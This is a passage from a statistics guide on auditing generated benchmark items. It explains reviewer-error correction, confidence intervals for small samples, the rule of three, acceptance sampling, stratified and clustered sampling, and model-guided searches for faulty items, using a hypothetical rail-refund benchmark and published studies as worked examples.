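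To choose between them, auditors need two further figures. Sensitivity is the share of bad items that reviewers reject, and specificity is the share of good items that they pass. If b is the true share of bad items, then

rejected share = sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b).

The first term is the bad items that reviewers catch, and the second is the good items that they reject by mistake. Solving for b gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

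b = (rejected share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose reviewers reject 5% of the items, catch 60% of the bad ones and never reject a good one. The true failure rate is 0.05/0.6, or 8.3%. If they also reject 3% of the good items, the true rate is (0.05 − 0.03)/0.57, or 3.5%. A small false-alarm rate makes such a difference because nearly all the items are good. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about language models that label rare rule-breaking posts.

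The correction can also give impossible results. If reviewers reject 5% of the items but the estimated specificity is 94%, the formula gives a negative failure rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an LLM judge, and three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue were below zero because the specificity estimate rested on just three labels. The formula is also unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. Reviewers at that level are hardly better than chance at telling good items from bad, and the formula's denominator is close to zero.

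If reviewers reject nothing, no correction can recover the true failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found this with an automatic check that reported no defects in one set of conversations. It also warns that the sensitivity (the share of bad items caught) has to describe the same decision as the failure rate, so one reviewer's sensitivity can't correct a rate that counts an item as failed when either of two reviewers rejects it. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of bad items, the pair catches 84%.

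### Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

Auditors can measure reviewers' sensitivity by adding items they know are bad and counting how many the reviewers reject. For *QAMPARI*, Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) generated questions automatically from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, then asked crowdworkers whether linked Wikipedia pages supported each answer. Most answers were correct, so a worker could have approved everything and seemed reliable. The researchers therefore planted wrong answers in 10% of the cases and dismissed workers who failed to spot them.

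For the rail benchmark, the auditors could take 20 items that a panel has checked thoroughly and spoil each one. They might change the key, make a second option correct, alter an arrival time or delete a condition from the refund rule. They would then mix these items, unmarked, with the 100 from the sample. If reviewers reject 12 of the 20, the estimated sensitivity is 0.6. The planted items don't count towards the failure rate, and the auditors must remove them before release.

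Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the reviewers' sensitivity. With 12 caught, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. If reviewers reject 5% of the real items and raise no false alarms, the corrected failure rate could be from about 6% to 13%, before allowing for the uncertainty in the 5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes both sources of uncertainty by recalculating the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the sample, the sensitivity and the specificity.

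The estimate also depends on which errors the auditors plant. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted into scientific papers. It found 66.7% of the mistakes in formulas but only 53.8% of those in cross-references, so a different mixture would have produced a different total. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which used 100 planted errors, reports that every AI system it tested struggled with omissions. The paper also acknowledges that planted errors may not resemble naturally occurring ones.

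Obvious planted errors are an especially misleading test of reviewers, because catching them shows that reviewers are paying attention, not that they can find subtle mistakes. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers marked down replies that belonged to a different request more than 97% of the time, yet still under-reported factual errors. Auditors can make planted errors more realistic by copying faults from items that reviewers rejected in earlier rounds, but this leaves out any kind of fault that nobody has caught before.

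Auditors also need items that they know are good, because planted errors don't measure false alarms. They can mix in items that several experts have solved independently and discussed, for example, and count how many the reviewers reject.

It is better to plant errors in the audit itself than to give reviewers a separate test, because people judge differently when errors are more common. On the labelling platform that Epping and colleagues studied, a third of the images had known answers, and users received feedback on those. When half of these images were cancerous instead of a fifth, users missed fewer cancerous cells among the remaining images but raised more false alarms. A separate test in which half the items are bad could therefore make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they will be in the audit. Planting the errors in the audit lets reviewers judge them under the same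 conditions as the real items.

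## How much can a sample of 50, 100 or 200 items show?

Even reviewers who make no mistakes judge only the items in the sample. Six of the rail company's 100 audited items failed, so the best estimate is that 6% of the whole set is faulty, but another random 100 might have contained three faulty items or ten. The company needs to know which failure rates for the whole set could reasonably have produced its result.

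### Which failure rates fit the result?

Suppose a share p of a large set is faulty and auditors draw n items at random. The chance that exactly k of them fail follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. If exactly 6% of the rail items are faulty, a sample of 100 will contain exactly six faulty items only 17% of the time. The formula assumes that the auditors chose the sample size in advance, that the reviewers' verdicts are correct and that the items are unrelated, so that one failure makes no other failure more likely.

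Auditors can find the range of plausible rates by trying different values of p. If 12.6% of the set were faulty, a sample of 100 would contain six or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time. If 2.2% were faulty, it would contain six or more only 2.5% of the time. Rates outside these limits fit the result poorly, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2% to 12.6%, or about 90 to 500 faulty items among the 4,000.

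C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published this method in 1934. Statisticians call the result the exact interval because it comes directly from the binomial formula. Its two ends solve

P(k or more failures, if p = lower limit) = 0.025
P(k or fewer failures, if p = upper limit) = 0.025.

The table gives the exact interval for three observed failure rates.

| Observed failure rate | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
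|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% to 10.6% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 0.5% to 5.0% |
| 6% | 1.3% to 16.5% | 2.2% to 12.6% | 3.1% to 10.2% |
| 10% | 3.3% to 21.8% | 4.9% to 17.6% | 6.2% to 15.0% |

Doubling the sample narrows the confidence interval by only about a third, and halving its width takes roughly four times as many items. Yuan and colleagues found six faults in 80 items and report a rate of 7.5%, but their result is consistent with any true rate from 2.8% to 15.6%.

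The "95%" means that if many auditors each drew a random sample and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rail company's own rate lies between 2.2% and 12.6%. That claim would also need an assumption about which rates were likely before the audit.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, calculated how precise such audits are for a batch of 1,000 labelled examples. With a sample of 100, an estimated error rate of 5% has a margin of about 4 points either way, and an estimate of 10% has a margin of 5.5 points. With a sample of 200, the margins are 2.75 and 3.75 points. Klie and colleagues consider estimates from samples of this size too imprecise to be useful. They can still be useful for some purposes, since an estimate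 of 5%, give or take 4 points, is enough to rule out a failure rate of 20%. But that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a very good set, with 1% of its items faulty, from a mediocre one with 9%.

### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

Most introductory courses teach a simpler formula, known as the Wald interval:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n).

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the observed rate varies from sample to sample. The formula treats this variation as a symmetrical bell curve, which works well for large samples and rates near 50%. For six failures in 100, it gives a range of 1.3% to 10.7%, and both ends are too low.

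The formula does much worse when failures are rare. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, even if only ten items were checked. With one failure in 150 items, the interval runs from −0.6% to 2.0%. A negative failure rate is impossible, and the upper end is well below the exact limit of 3.7%.

A larger sample does not reliably solve the problem. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example from industrial quality control, where 0.5% of products are defective. The textbook interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 products, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. This happens because samples of this size often contain exactly one defect, and the interval for one defect ends just above 0.5% with 591 products but just below it with 592.

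*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports the same weakness in language-model test scores, which follow the same mathematics. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve. In simulations with 100 questions, 95% textbook intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. On a real test with 20 questions, some intervals had zero width and others extended beyond 100%.

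Edwin Wilson published a better approximation in 1927. The textbook formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which may be misleadingly low. Wilson's method tries out each possible true rate p, calculates the standard error from p itself, and keeps p if the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it. With z = 1.96 and an observed rate of r, the interval is

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

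For six failures in 100, this gives 2.8% to 12.5%, close to the exact interval.

Statisticians disagree about whether the exact interval or Wilson's is better. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, averaged the coverage of 95% intervals over all possible true rates. With samples of 50, the exact interval contained the true rate 96.9% of the time, Wilson's 95.2% and the textbook interval 90.1%. Agresti and Coull prefer Wilson's because the exact interval is wider than it needs to be, and Bowyer and colleagues agree. Klie and colleagues prefer the exact interval because it is conservative.

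Wilson's interval can miss very low failure rates, which matters for audits. If the true failure rate is about 0.2% and auditors review 100 items, the interval contains it only 84% of the time. When it misses, a single failure has put the whole interval above the true rate, so the audit makes the set look worse than it is, which is the safer mistake before a release. Either method is adequate for a sample of 50 to 200 items, and free statistical software calculates both.

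Agresti and Coull also offer a shortcut for calculating a 95% interval by hand, which is to add two failures and two passes to the results and then use the textbook formula. Six failures in 100 become eight in 104, and the interval is 2.6% to 12.8%.

### When no item fails

A clean sample is good news, but it does not show that the set is clean. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance that n random items are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Auditors can ask how large p could be before a clean sample becomes surprising, and they usually take a chance of 5% as the limit:

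(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Surgeons might otherwise read too much into a report that an operation has had no complications so far. The paper advises using the rule only for samples of more than 30, because the approximation is poor for smaller ones.

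| Items reviewed, none faulty | Highest failure rate still plausible | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Finding no faults in a sample of 100 from the 4,000 rail items would therefore still be compatible with about 120 faulty items in the full set. Gill and colleagues adopted a prompt partly because all 16 questions in a sample passed, but that result was compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%.

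These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is at the upper end. A two-sided interval splits that risk between its two ends, which raises the upper limit after a clean sample to about 3.7/n, or 3.6% for 100 items. Auditors who publish a limit should say which kind it is.

The same equation gives the sample size needed to support a particular claim. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) writes it as

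n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)),

where ε is the highest acceptable failure rate and δ is the accepted risk of error. With δ at 5%, auditors need 59 clean items to show that the rate is at most 5%, and 299 to show that it is at most 1%. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, calculate that it takes 2,995 clean results to show a rate below 0.1%. Their example concerns false alarms from detectors of AI-written text, but the calculation is the same for benchmark items.

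Mandap and colleagues point out that the calculation holds only if auditors fix the sample size before seeing any results. Suppose a team plans to review 100 items, finds a failure, repairs it and carries on until it has seen 100 clean items in a row. Even a set with many faults will eventually produce such a run, so the team can't use the run to claim a failure rate below 3%. Auditors who want to decide when to stop as results come in need a method designed for that.

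### One failure in 150

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a careful audit with a nearly perfect result. The benchmark has 959 multiple-choice questions and tests whether misleading text can make a model miss questions it otherwise answers correctly. Each question comes with three short passages. One gives the right answer, one makes a false claim, and one makes a true claim about a different year, place or person. The researchers built the items from public data, with help from GPT-6 Astra on some of the wording.

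The questions were finalised, and 150 of them chosen, before the review began. Six people who had not helped build the items audited the sample. Two of them judged each item independently, and both approved it in 149 cases. In the remaining item, the question named a Jamie Elliott, while two of the passages named a James Harry Elliott. One reviewer objected that these might be different people, and a third reviewer confirmed the fault.

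The reviewers found one failure in 150 questions, a rate of 0.7%, but the exact interval extends from almost zero to 3.7%. The full set of 959 could therefore contain about 35 faulty questions. The audit still shows that the set is mostly sound by the reviewers' standards, because a failure rate of 5% or 10% would very rarely produce so few failures.

The interval was calculated as if the 150 items were a simple random sample, but Wang and colleagues sampled some groups more heavily than others. They took 50 of the 192 questions about people and places that share a name, but only 15 of the 200 that ask for a US state's minimum wage on different dates. The one failure came from the heavily sampled group, so weighting each group by its size lowers the estimated failure rate from 0.7% to 0.4%. For the minimum-wage questions alone, a failure rate of up to 18% is still plausible even though all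 15 sampled items were clean. Because those questions come from fixed templates, a fault in the template would probably appear in all 15, but a sample this small could easily miss errors in individual figures.

The reviewers also assumed that the source facts were correct and did not look anything up. They checked whether each passage supported the intended answer and whether the false passage differed from the correct one only in that answer. The upper limit of 3.7% therefore applies to the share of items that fail these checks, not to the share of questions with a wrong fact in the answer key.

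### The number reviewed matters more than the percentage

The percentage of items checked is a poor guide to an audit's precision, which depends mainly on the number checked. One per cent of a set of 1,000 is ten items, which could all pass even if 25% of the set would fail. One per cent of 100,000 is 1,000 items, enough to estimate a failure rate of 5% to within about 1.4 points.

The size of the full set hardly affects how much a random sample can show, as long as the set is much larger than the sample. If 6% of the items are faulty, each randomly drawn item has a 6% chance of being faulty, whether the set has 4,000 items or 4 million. A sample of 100 therefore gives almost the same information about either set.

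Size does matter if auditors review a large part of the set, because they then know the condition of those items and are uncertain only about the rest. The finite-population correction allows for this by multiplying the standard error by

√((N − n) / (N − 1)),

where N is the number of items in the set. For 100 rail items out of 4,000, the factor is 0.99, so the correction makes almost no difference. For 100 items out of 200, it is 0.71, and the margin shrinks by 29%. If auditors review every item, it is zero.

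A common rule of thumb is to ignore the correction when the sample is less than a tenth of the set. Above that, Klie and colleagues recommend replacing the binomial formula with the hypergeometric one, which describes drawing without putting items back. If M of the N items are faulty, then

P(k failures) = C(M, k) × C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n).

*Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with a user over a long period, is small enough for the hypergeometric calculation to narrow the interval. An author reviewed a random sample of 100 of its 284 rules without seeing the verdicts of the automatic checks. Eight rules did not lead to a single correct action. The ordinary exact interval for this fault is 3.5% to 15.2%, while the hypergeometric interval is 4.6% to 13.7%, or between 13 and 39 of the 284 rules. The author found no rule linked to a tool in a way that misstated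 its purpose. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for that fault, and the hypergeometric formula lowers it to 2.1%, or six rules.

For MisleadQA, where people reviewed 16% of the set, the same correction lowers the upper limit from 3.7% to 3.3%, or from 35 questions to 32.

The correction applies only to claims about this set of 4,000 items. To estimate how often its generator will produce faulty items in the next batch, the rail company should use the ordinary interval, even if it has reviewed half of the set. For that purpose, the existing items are only a sample of what the generator can produce.

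### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Sometimes auditors only have to decide whether a batch is good enough to keep, and don't need to know its exact failure rate. Acceptance sampling, which the US military originally used to check deliveries of equipment, is designed for this decision. A plan sets how many items to review and how many failures to allow. If the sample contains more failures than the plan allows, the auditors reject the whole batch.

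Suppose the rail company wants at most a 5% risk of accepting a batch in which 5% of the items are faulty. Several plans achieve this, but they reject good batches at very different rates.

| Items to review | Failures allowed | Chance of accepting a batch with 5% faulty | Chance of accepting a batch with 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% | 87% |

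Requiring zero failures in a sample of 59 items takes the least reviewing, but it rejects almost half of the good batches. That may be acceptable when new batches are easy to generate. If each batch takes weeks to prepare, it makes more sense to review 124 items and allow two failures.

Klie and colleagues give a stricter plan for a batch of 1,000, in which reviewers inspect 428 items and reject the batch if more than eight are faulty. The plan is designed to reject a batch with 1% faulty items at most 1% of the time, and to accept one with 3% at most 10% of the time. Batches between 1% and 3% may be accepted or rejected, so the two limits should be far enough apart that either decision is acceptable in that range.

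Reviewers can save more work with sequential sampling, in which they judge items one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The stopping rules account for checking the results repeatedly. Klie and colleagues calculate that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer items than estimating the failure rate with a confidence interval.

A sequential plan saves more checking when a batch's error rate is clearly outside the plan's two limits than when it is between them. In simulations with a collection of news sentences, 6.4% of which had labelling errors, Klie and colleagues' strict sequential plan needed about 92 sentences on average, while estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have taken at least 803. For film reviews with 2.0% errors, which is between the plan's limits, the plan needed about 462 reviews on average, while an estimate would have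 taken at least 992.

Acceptance sampling tells auditors little about the actual failure rate. If they stop early because several of the first few items fail, the share of failures so far will tend to overstate the true rate. The method is therefore most useful while a benchmark is being built, for deciding whether to keep a batch or revise the prompt. People who use the finished benchmark need an estimate of its failure rate, so the final audit should have a fixed sample size.

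### Ten items per category

Auditors often want to compare parts of a set, but a sample large enough to assess the whole set may be far too small to compare its parts. Suppose a benchmark has ten categories, 6% of the items in each are faulty, and auditors review ten items per category. The chance of finding no faulty items in a category is 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, so about five categories will appear to have none. On average, one category will have at least two faulty items in its sample, an observed rate of 20% or more. The auditors might then rewrite the prompt for that category and keep the other prompts unchanged, although all ten categories have the same fault rate.

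A sample of ten items can reveal a severe problem, such as every label in a category being reversed. But if one of the ten fails, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.3% to 44.5%, which is too wide to show whether the category is better or worse than the rest.

Making a claim about every category also takes more items per category than making it about just one. With 59 clean items, auditors can show that one category's failure rate is at most 5%, with a 5% risk of error. If they do this for ten categories, the chance that at least one claim is wrong can be much higher. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* therefore divides the accepted risk by the number of claims. For ten categories, that leaves a risk of 0.5% each, which requires 104 clean items per category, or 1,040 in total. Few projects can audit that many, so most should report a rate for the whole set and describe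 the category results as a search for obvious problems.

Comparing generators is just as difficult. Zheng and colleagues audited 25 items from each of six models. Suppose one of generator A's 25 items fails (4%) and five of generator B's do (20%). If the generators were equally good, six failures would still split at least this unevenly 19% of the time. If A had no failures, B would need six for the difference to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and five would just miss it.

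The standard error of the difference between two separate samples is

√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B).

Comparing two generators takes many items because both samples contribute uncertainty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%, auditors would need about 430 items from each generator. For 5% and 15%, they would need about 140 from each. With 25 items from each generator, an audit can identify one that fails very often, but it cannot rank several that are reasonably good.

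### How low does the failure rate have to be?

The answer depends on what people will use the benchmark for, and wrong answer keys show why. Let K be the share of items with a wrong key, a the share of the other items that a model answers correctly, and m the share of wrong keys that its answers happen to match. Its score is then

score = (1 − K) × a + K × m.

Suppose 4% of the keys are wrong. A model that always gives the right answer never matches a wrong key, so it scores 96%. A model that scores above 96% must have matched some of the wrong keys.

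The ceiling that wrong answer keys put on scores is a particular problem for strong models. Suppose one model answers 99% of the sound items correctly and another 97%, so the first makes a third as many mistakes. If 4% of all items have wrong keys and neither model matches any of them, the models score 95.0% and 93.1%. Their apparent error rates are then 5.0% and 6.9%, and the first no longer looks three times as reliable.

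Now suppose that model A answers 92% of the sound items correctly and model B 90%. If they match wrong keys equally often, A still leads, but the two-point gap shrinks to 1.92 points. This is the harmless case that Yuan and colleagues assumed. The general formula is

observed gap = (1 − K) × true gap + K × (m_A − m_B).

Wrong keys may favour B. The key to Ana's refund question was €80, which is the answer a model would give if it applied a full refund to every cancellation. If B makes many of the same mistakes as the generator, it may match half of the wrong keys while A matches none. A would then score 88.3% and B 88.4%, putting the weaker model ahead. If B matched every wrong key, it would lead by 2.1 points.

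*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) sampled 160 examples from each of four human-labelled datasets that test whether a text agrees with its source. Experts re-examined the examples on which language models disagreed with the original label, and found that between 6% and 21% of the labels in each sample were wrong. Some errors may remain, because the experts did not check examples where the models and the label agreed.

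Nahum and colleagues then compared nine models on the original and corrected labels. DeBERTa-v3, a small model they had trained on data from the same sources, fell from second place to eighth. GPT-4, which had no such training, rose from third to first. The researchers suggest that the small model had learned the biases in the faulty labels. The error rates here were higher than 4%, but the result shows that wrong labels don't always affect models equally.

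Auditors can calculate how low the failure rate must be to rule out a reversal. In the worst case, the weaker model matches every wrong key and the stronger model none. For a true gap of g, the weaker model then overtakes if K × 1 is greater than (1 − K) × g, which means that K must be greater than

g / (1 + g).

| True gap between models | Share of wrong keys that could reverse it | Clean items needed to rule this out |
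|---|---|---|
| 1 point | more than 1.0% | 302 |
| 2 points | more than 2.0% | 152 |
| 5 points | more than 4.8% | 62 |
| 10 points | more than 9.1% | 32 |

The last column uses the one-sided limit for a sample with no wrong keys. If the auditors find even one, they need a larger sample to support the same claim. For a two-point gap, one wrong key raises the required sample from 152 items to 241.

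A benchmark also needs enough items to detect a difference between models. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), which re-examines a set of questions about Mexican regulations, compares models on the same 98 items. The test uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't help to separate them. If all of these items favour the same model, six are needed to reach significance at the 5% level, which is a gap of about six points. With only five, a result this one-sided would occur by chance 6% of the time. A two-point lead on a benchmark of this size is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, even if every answer key is correct.

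The worst case in the table is unlikely, since it requires one model to match every wrong key and the other to match none. Auditors can see how close a benchmark comes to this case by checking the models' answers to the items with wrong keys. They should also count wrong keys separately from other failures, because a correctly keyed item with an implausible story does not lower the maximum score.

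## Which items should be drawn for review?

The confidence interval for the rail company's audit depends on how the company chose its 100 items. A computer drew them at random from the 4,000 that had passed the filters, so each of those had the same chance of review. Auditors who draw a simple random sample like this should record the seed, the number that starts the computer's random sequence, so that others can repeat the draw.

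Taking the first 100 items in the file saves no time, and reviewers would see only delay items if the generator wrote those first. Taking every 40th item would draw all 100 from the same template if the items rotate through four templates.

### Ten scenarios from each list

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,072 scenarios, across 16 categories of risk, that test whether AI agents stay within their authority and avoid unsafe actions. In each category, experts wrote seven scenarios, and GPT-5.4 used them as examples to generate 100 more. Claude Opus 4.7 helped score these candidates, and a program kept 60 per category, using the scores and limits on the number of similar scenarios.

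Two reviewers then judged ten generated scenarios from each category, 160 out of 960. They rated the risk label, the realism and the design of the agent's tools from 1 to 5, and a verdict counted as a pass if all three ratings were at least 3. Of the 320 verdicts, 307 (95.9%) were passes. The reviewers gave the same verdict on 147 of the 160 scenarios (91.9%).

The reviewers never rejected the same scenario, which makes their agreement less reassuring. For each of the 13 failing verdicts, the other reviewer passed the scenario. The failure rate is therefore 8.1% if one rejection is enough and zero if both reviewers must reject. Krippendorff's alpha is −0.04, no better than chance.

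Jia, Tong and colleagues chose the ten scenarios in each category by their "retained post-filtering order" but do not say what determined that order. If it followed the scores, the reviewers saw the highest-scoring sixth of each category, and the other 800 scenarios could be worse. If it followed the order of generation, they saw the earliest scenarios, and later ones may be more contrived because the generator had already used the obvious ideas. The order may also have nothing to do with quality, in which case the sample is about as good as a random one.

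A confidence interval does not account for this uncertainty, because it covers only the variation from random sampling. Drawing ten scenarios at random from each category would have removed the problem without requiring more review.

### Items that fail together

Suppose the generator wrote the rail items in groups of five, with each group based on one refund rule. A badly worded rule could spoil all five items. Auditors may want to review whole groups so that they read each rule only once. But 20 groups of five contain less information than 100 unrelated items.

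How much less depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if items in the same group fail independently, and 1 if each group always passes or fails as a whole. Let σ² be the variance of a single verdict and m the number of items per group. The total number of failures in a group has a variance made up of m separate variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

variance of group total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

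With independent items, the variance would be just mσ². The extra factor is called the design effect, and dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For groups of five with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 100 items carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. If none of the 100 fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 9% for the failure rate, rather than the 3% it would give for 100 independent items.

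| ρ, for 20 groups of five | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate upper limit if no item fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 71 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33 | 9% |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 15% |

These limits are rough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same correction to harmful requests built from templates but points out that the design effect only approximates the variance. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group. For 20 clean groups of five with ρ = 0.5, that model gives an upper limit of about 6.4%, still twice the figure for independent items. A clean sample contains no evidence about ρ, so auditors have to estimate it from earlier rounds or assume a cautious value.

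The loss of information can be very large when many items share a source. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions generated from each rule. Across 30 models, the average ρ for correct answers was about 0.9. The design effect was therefore about 40, so the benchmark carried as much information as roughly 130 independent questions, and the margin around a score of 75% grew from 1.2 points to 7.5. Auditors need a separate estimate of ρ for faulty items, because these figures describe only whether models answer correctly.

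If reviewers draw individual items at random from the whole set, the ordinary confidence interval holds for that set, though not for future batches, even if the faults come in groups. If the company had used only 20 refund rules, even a review of all 4,000 items would be weak evidence about how the generator handles other rules.

If reading the source material takes a long time, a compromise is to review fewer items per group, from more groups. With ρ = 0.5, two items from each of 50 groups have an effective sample size of 67, twice that of five items from each of 20 groups.

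Auditors who review groups of items have to account for the grouping in their analysis. One method, available in the Python library *evalci* (2026), is a bootstrap that resamples whole groups and measures how much the result varies. If the auditors find no faulty items, this method can't give a useful upper limit on the fault rate, because no resample will contain faulty items either. When Bowyer and colleagues compared intervals for test scores on grouped questions, only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups were reliable at every sample size.

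Verdicts on the same item are also not independent. The 320 verdicts on ForesightSafety-SAGE cover 160 scenarios, so an interval should use a sample size of 160. Kaur describes a similar problem with Anthropic's results for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts produced a harmful response, but it had sampled five responses per prompt, so the share of harmful responses cannot be calculated from that figure.

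### Drawing from each category

Only 3% of the rail items are tagged as lost-ticket, so a random sample of 100 would include about three of them. To learn more about small categories, auditors can use a stratified sample, drawing a chosen number of items from each category, or stratum. For example, the company could review 25 items from each category.

| Category | Share of the set | Failures in 25 items | Failure rate |
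|---|---|---|---|
| Delays | 50% | 1 | 4% |
| Cancellations | 30% | 1 | 4% |
| Missed connections | 17% | 2 | 8% |
| Lost tickets | 3% | 10 | 40% |

In total, 14 of the 100 items failed, but 14% is a poor estimate for the whole set because a quarter of the sample came from its smallest and worst category. The company needs to weight each category's failure rate p by the category's share W of the set:

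estimated rate = Σ W × p.

This gives 0.50 × 4% + 0.30 × 4% + 0.17 × 8% + 0.03 × 40%, or 5.8%. The set therefore has about 230 faulty items, not 560. The unweighted rate can also be too low. If the only failures had been three of the 25 delay items, the unweighted rate would be 3% and the weighted rate 6%. ForesightSafety-SAGE did not need weights, because it has 60 generated scenarios in every category.

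With n items drawn from each category, the standard error of the weighted rate is

√(Σ W² × p(1 − p)/n).

Here it is 2.5 points, compared with 2.3 points for a simple random sample of 100. The equal draws made the estimate for the whole set slightly less precise, but they revealed a serious problem with lost tickets. The formula has the same weakness as the textbook interval, since a category with no failures appears to add no uncertainty.

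The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to divide a sample among categories to get the most precise overall estimate. Each category's sample should be proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)), so large categories with uncertain verdicts get the most reviews. For the rail set, this gives samples of 45, 27, 21 and 7 items and a standard error of 2.2 points. The improvement is so small that the company may as well choose its sample sizes based on which categories it wants to know about.

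### Searching for faulty items

Reviewing random items is an inefficient way to find and repair as many faults as possible, because most items are sound. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used the answers of 40 to 91 language models to choose items for expert review. Like Jiang and colleagues, they looked for items on which success correlated weakly or negatively with success on the others. They sent reviewers the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, up to 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty.

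Some of these faults are hard to see without the models' answers. In GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the answer to one question is $7, but the automatic marking rejected "$7.00". A safety benchmark asked for a story about a scheming "bird" (slang for a woman) who works in technology. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores.

The search still misses faults. Earlier reviewers had found 88 invalid questions among 997 from GSM8K, and the new search led an expert to 16 more. But when Truong and colleagues tested three statistical signals on the 88 known cases, none flagged them all, and each flagged different questions. According to Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work, each signal finds many errors at first and then quickly levels off. Truong and colleagues recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models by at least ten organisations, which the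 builders of a new benchmark may not have.

The 84% applies only to those 50 questions, which the researchers chose because they looked suspicious, so it isn't the benchmark's overall failure rate. If 42 of 50 flagged items in a set of 1,000 are faulty, the overall rate is at least 4.2%, but it could be much higher, because nobody has read the other 950.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, provide figures for both groups. They looked for items on which stronger models were less likely to give the official answer, using 114 models and seven benchmarks. The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items. About 81% of the flagged items had a wrong or debatable answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Together these give

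(874 × 0.81 + 18,290 × 0.03) / 19,164 = 6.6%.

The method missed more than 500 of the roughly 1,250 problem items. The share of problem items falls as reviewers go down the list of flagged items, from 93% in the more suspicious half to about 69% in the other half. GPT-5.4 made these judgements from other models' assessments, so the exact figures are less certain than those from a human review would be.

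Auditors can get both a list of faults and a failure rate by treating flagged and unflagged items as two strata. Suppose the rail company reviews all 200 flagged items and finds 100 faulty, then draws 100 of the 3,800 unflagged items at random and finds three faulty. The estimated failure rate is (100 + 3,800 × 0.03) / 4,000, or 5.4%. The 95% confidence interval is 3.1% to 10.6%. All of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged items, so any further reviews should be drawn from them.

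### Letting results guide the next draw

Auditors may also want to stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. An ordinary confidence interval needs a sample size fixed in advance, but a confidence sequence lets them stop after any review. It is a series of intervals, one after each review, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate.

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a bet against each possible failure rate. Suppose auditors want to rule out a rate of 10% or more. They start with an imaginary £1. Each sound item multiplies the money by 1.1, and each faulty one multiplies it by 0.1. If the true rate is 10%, the bet is fair, because on average the money is multiplied by

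0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

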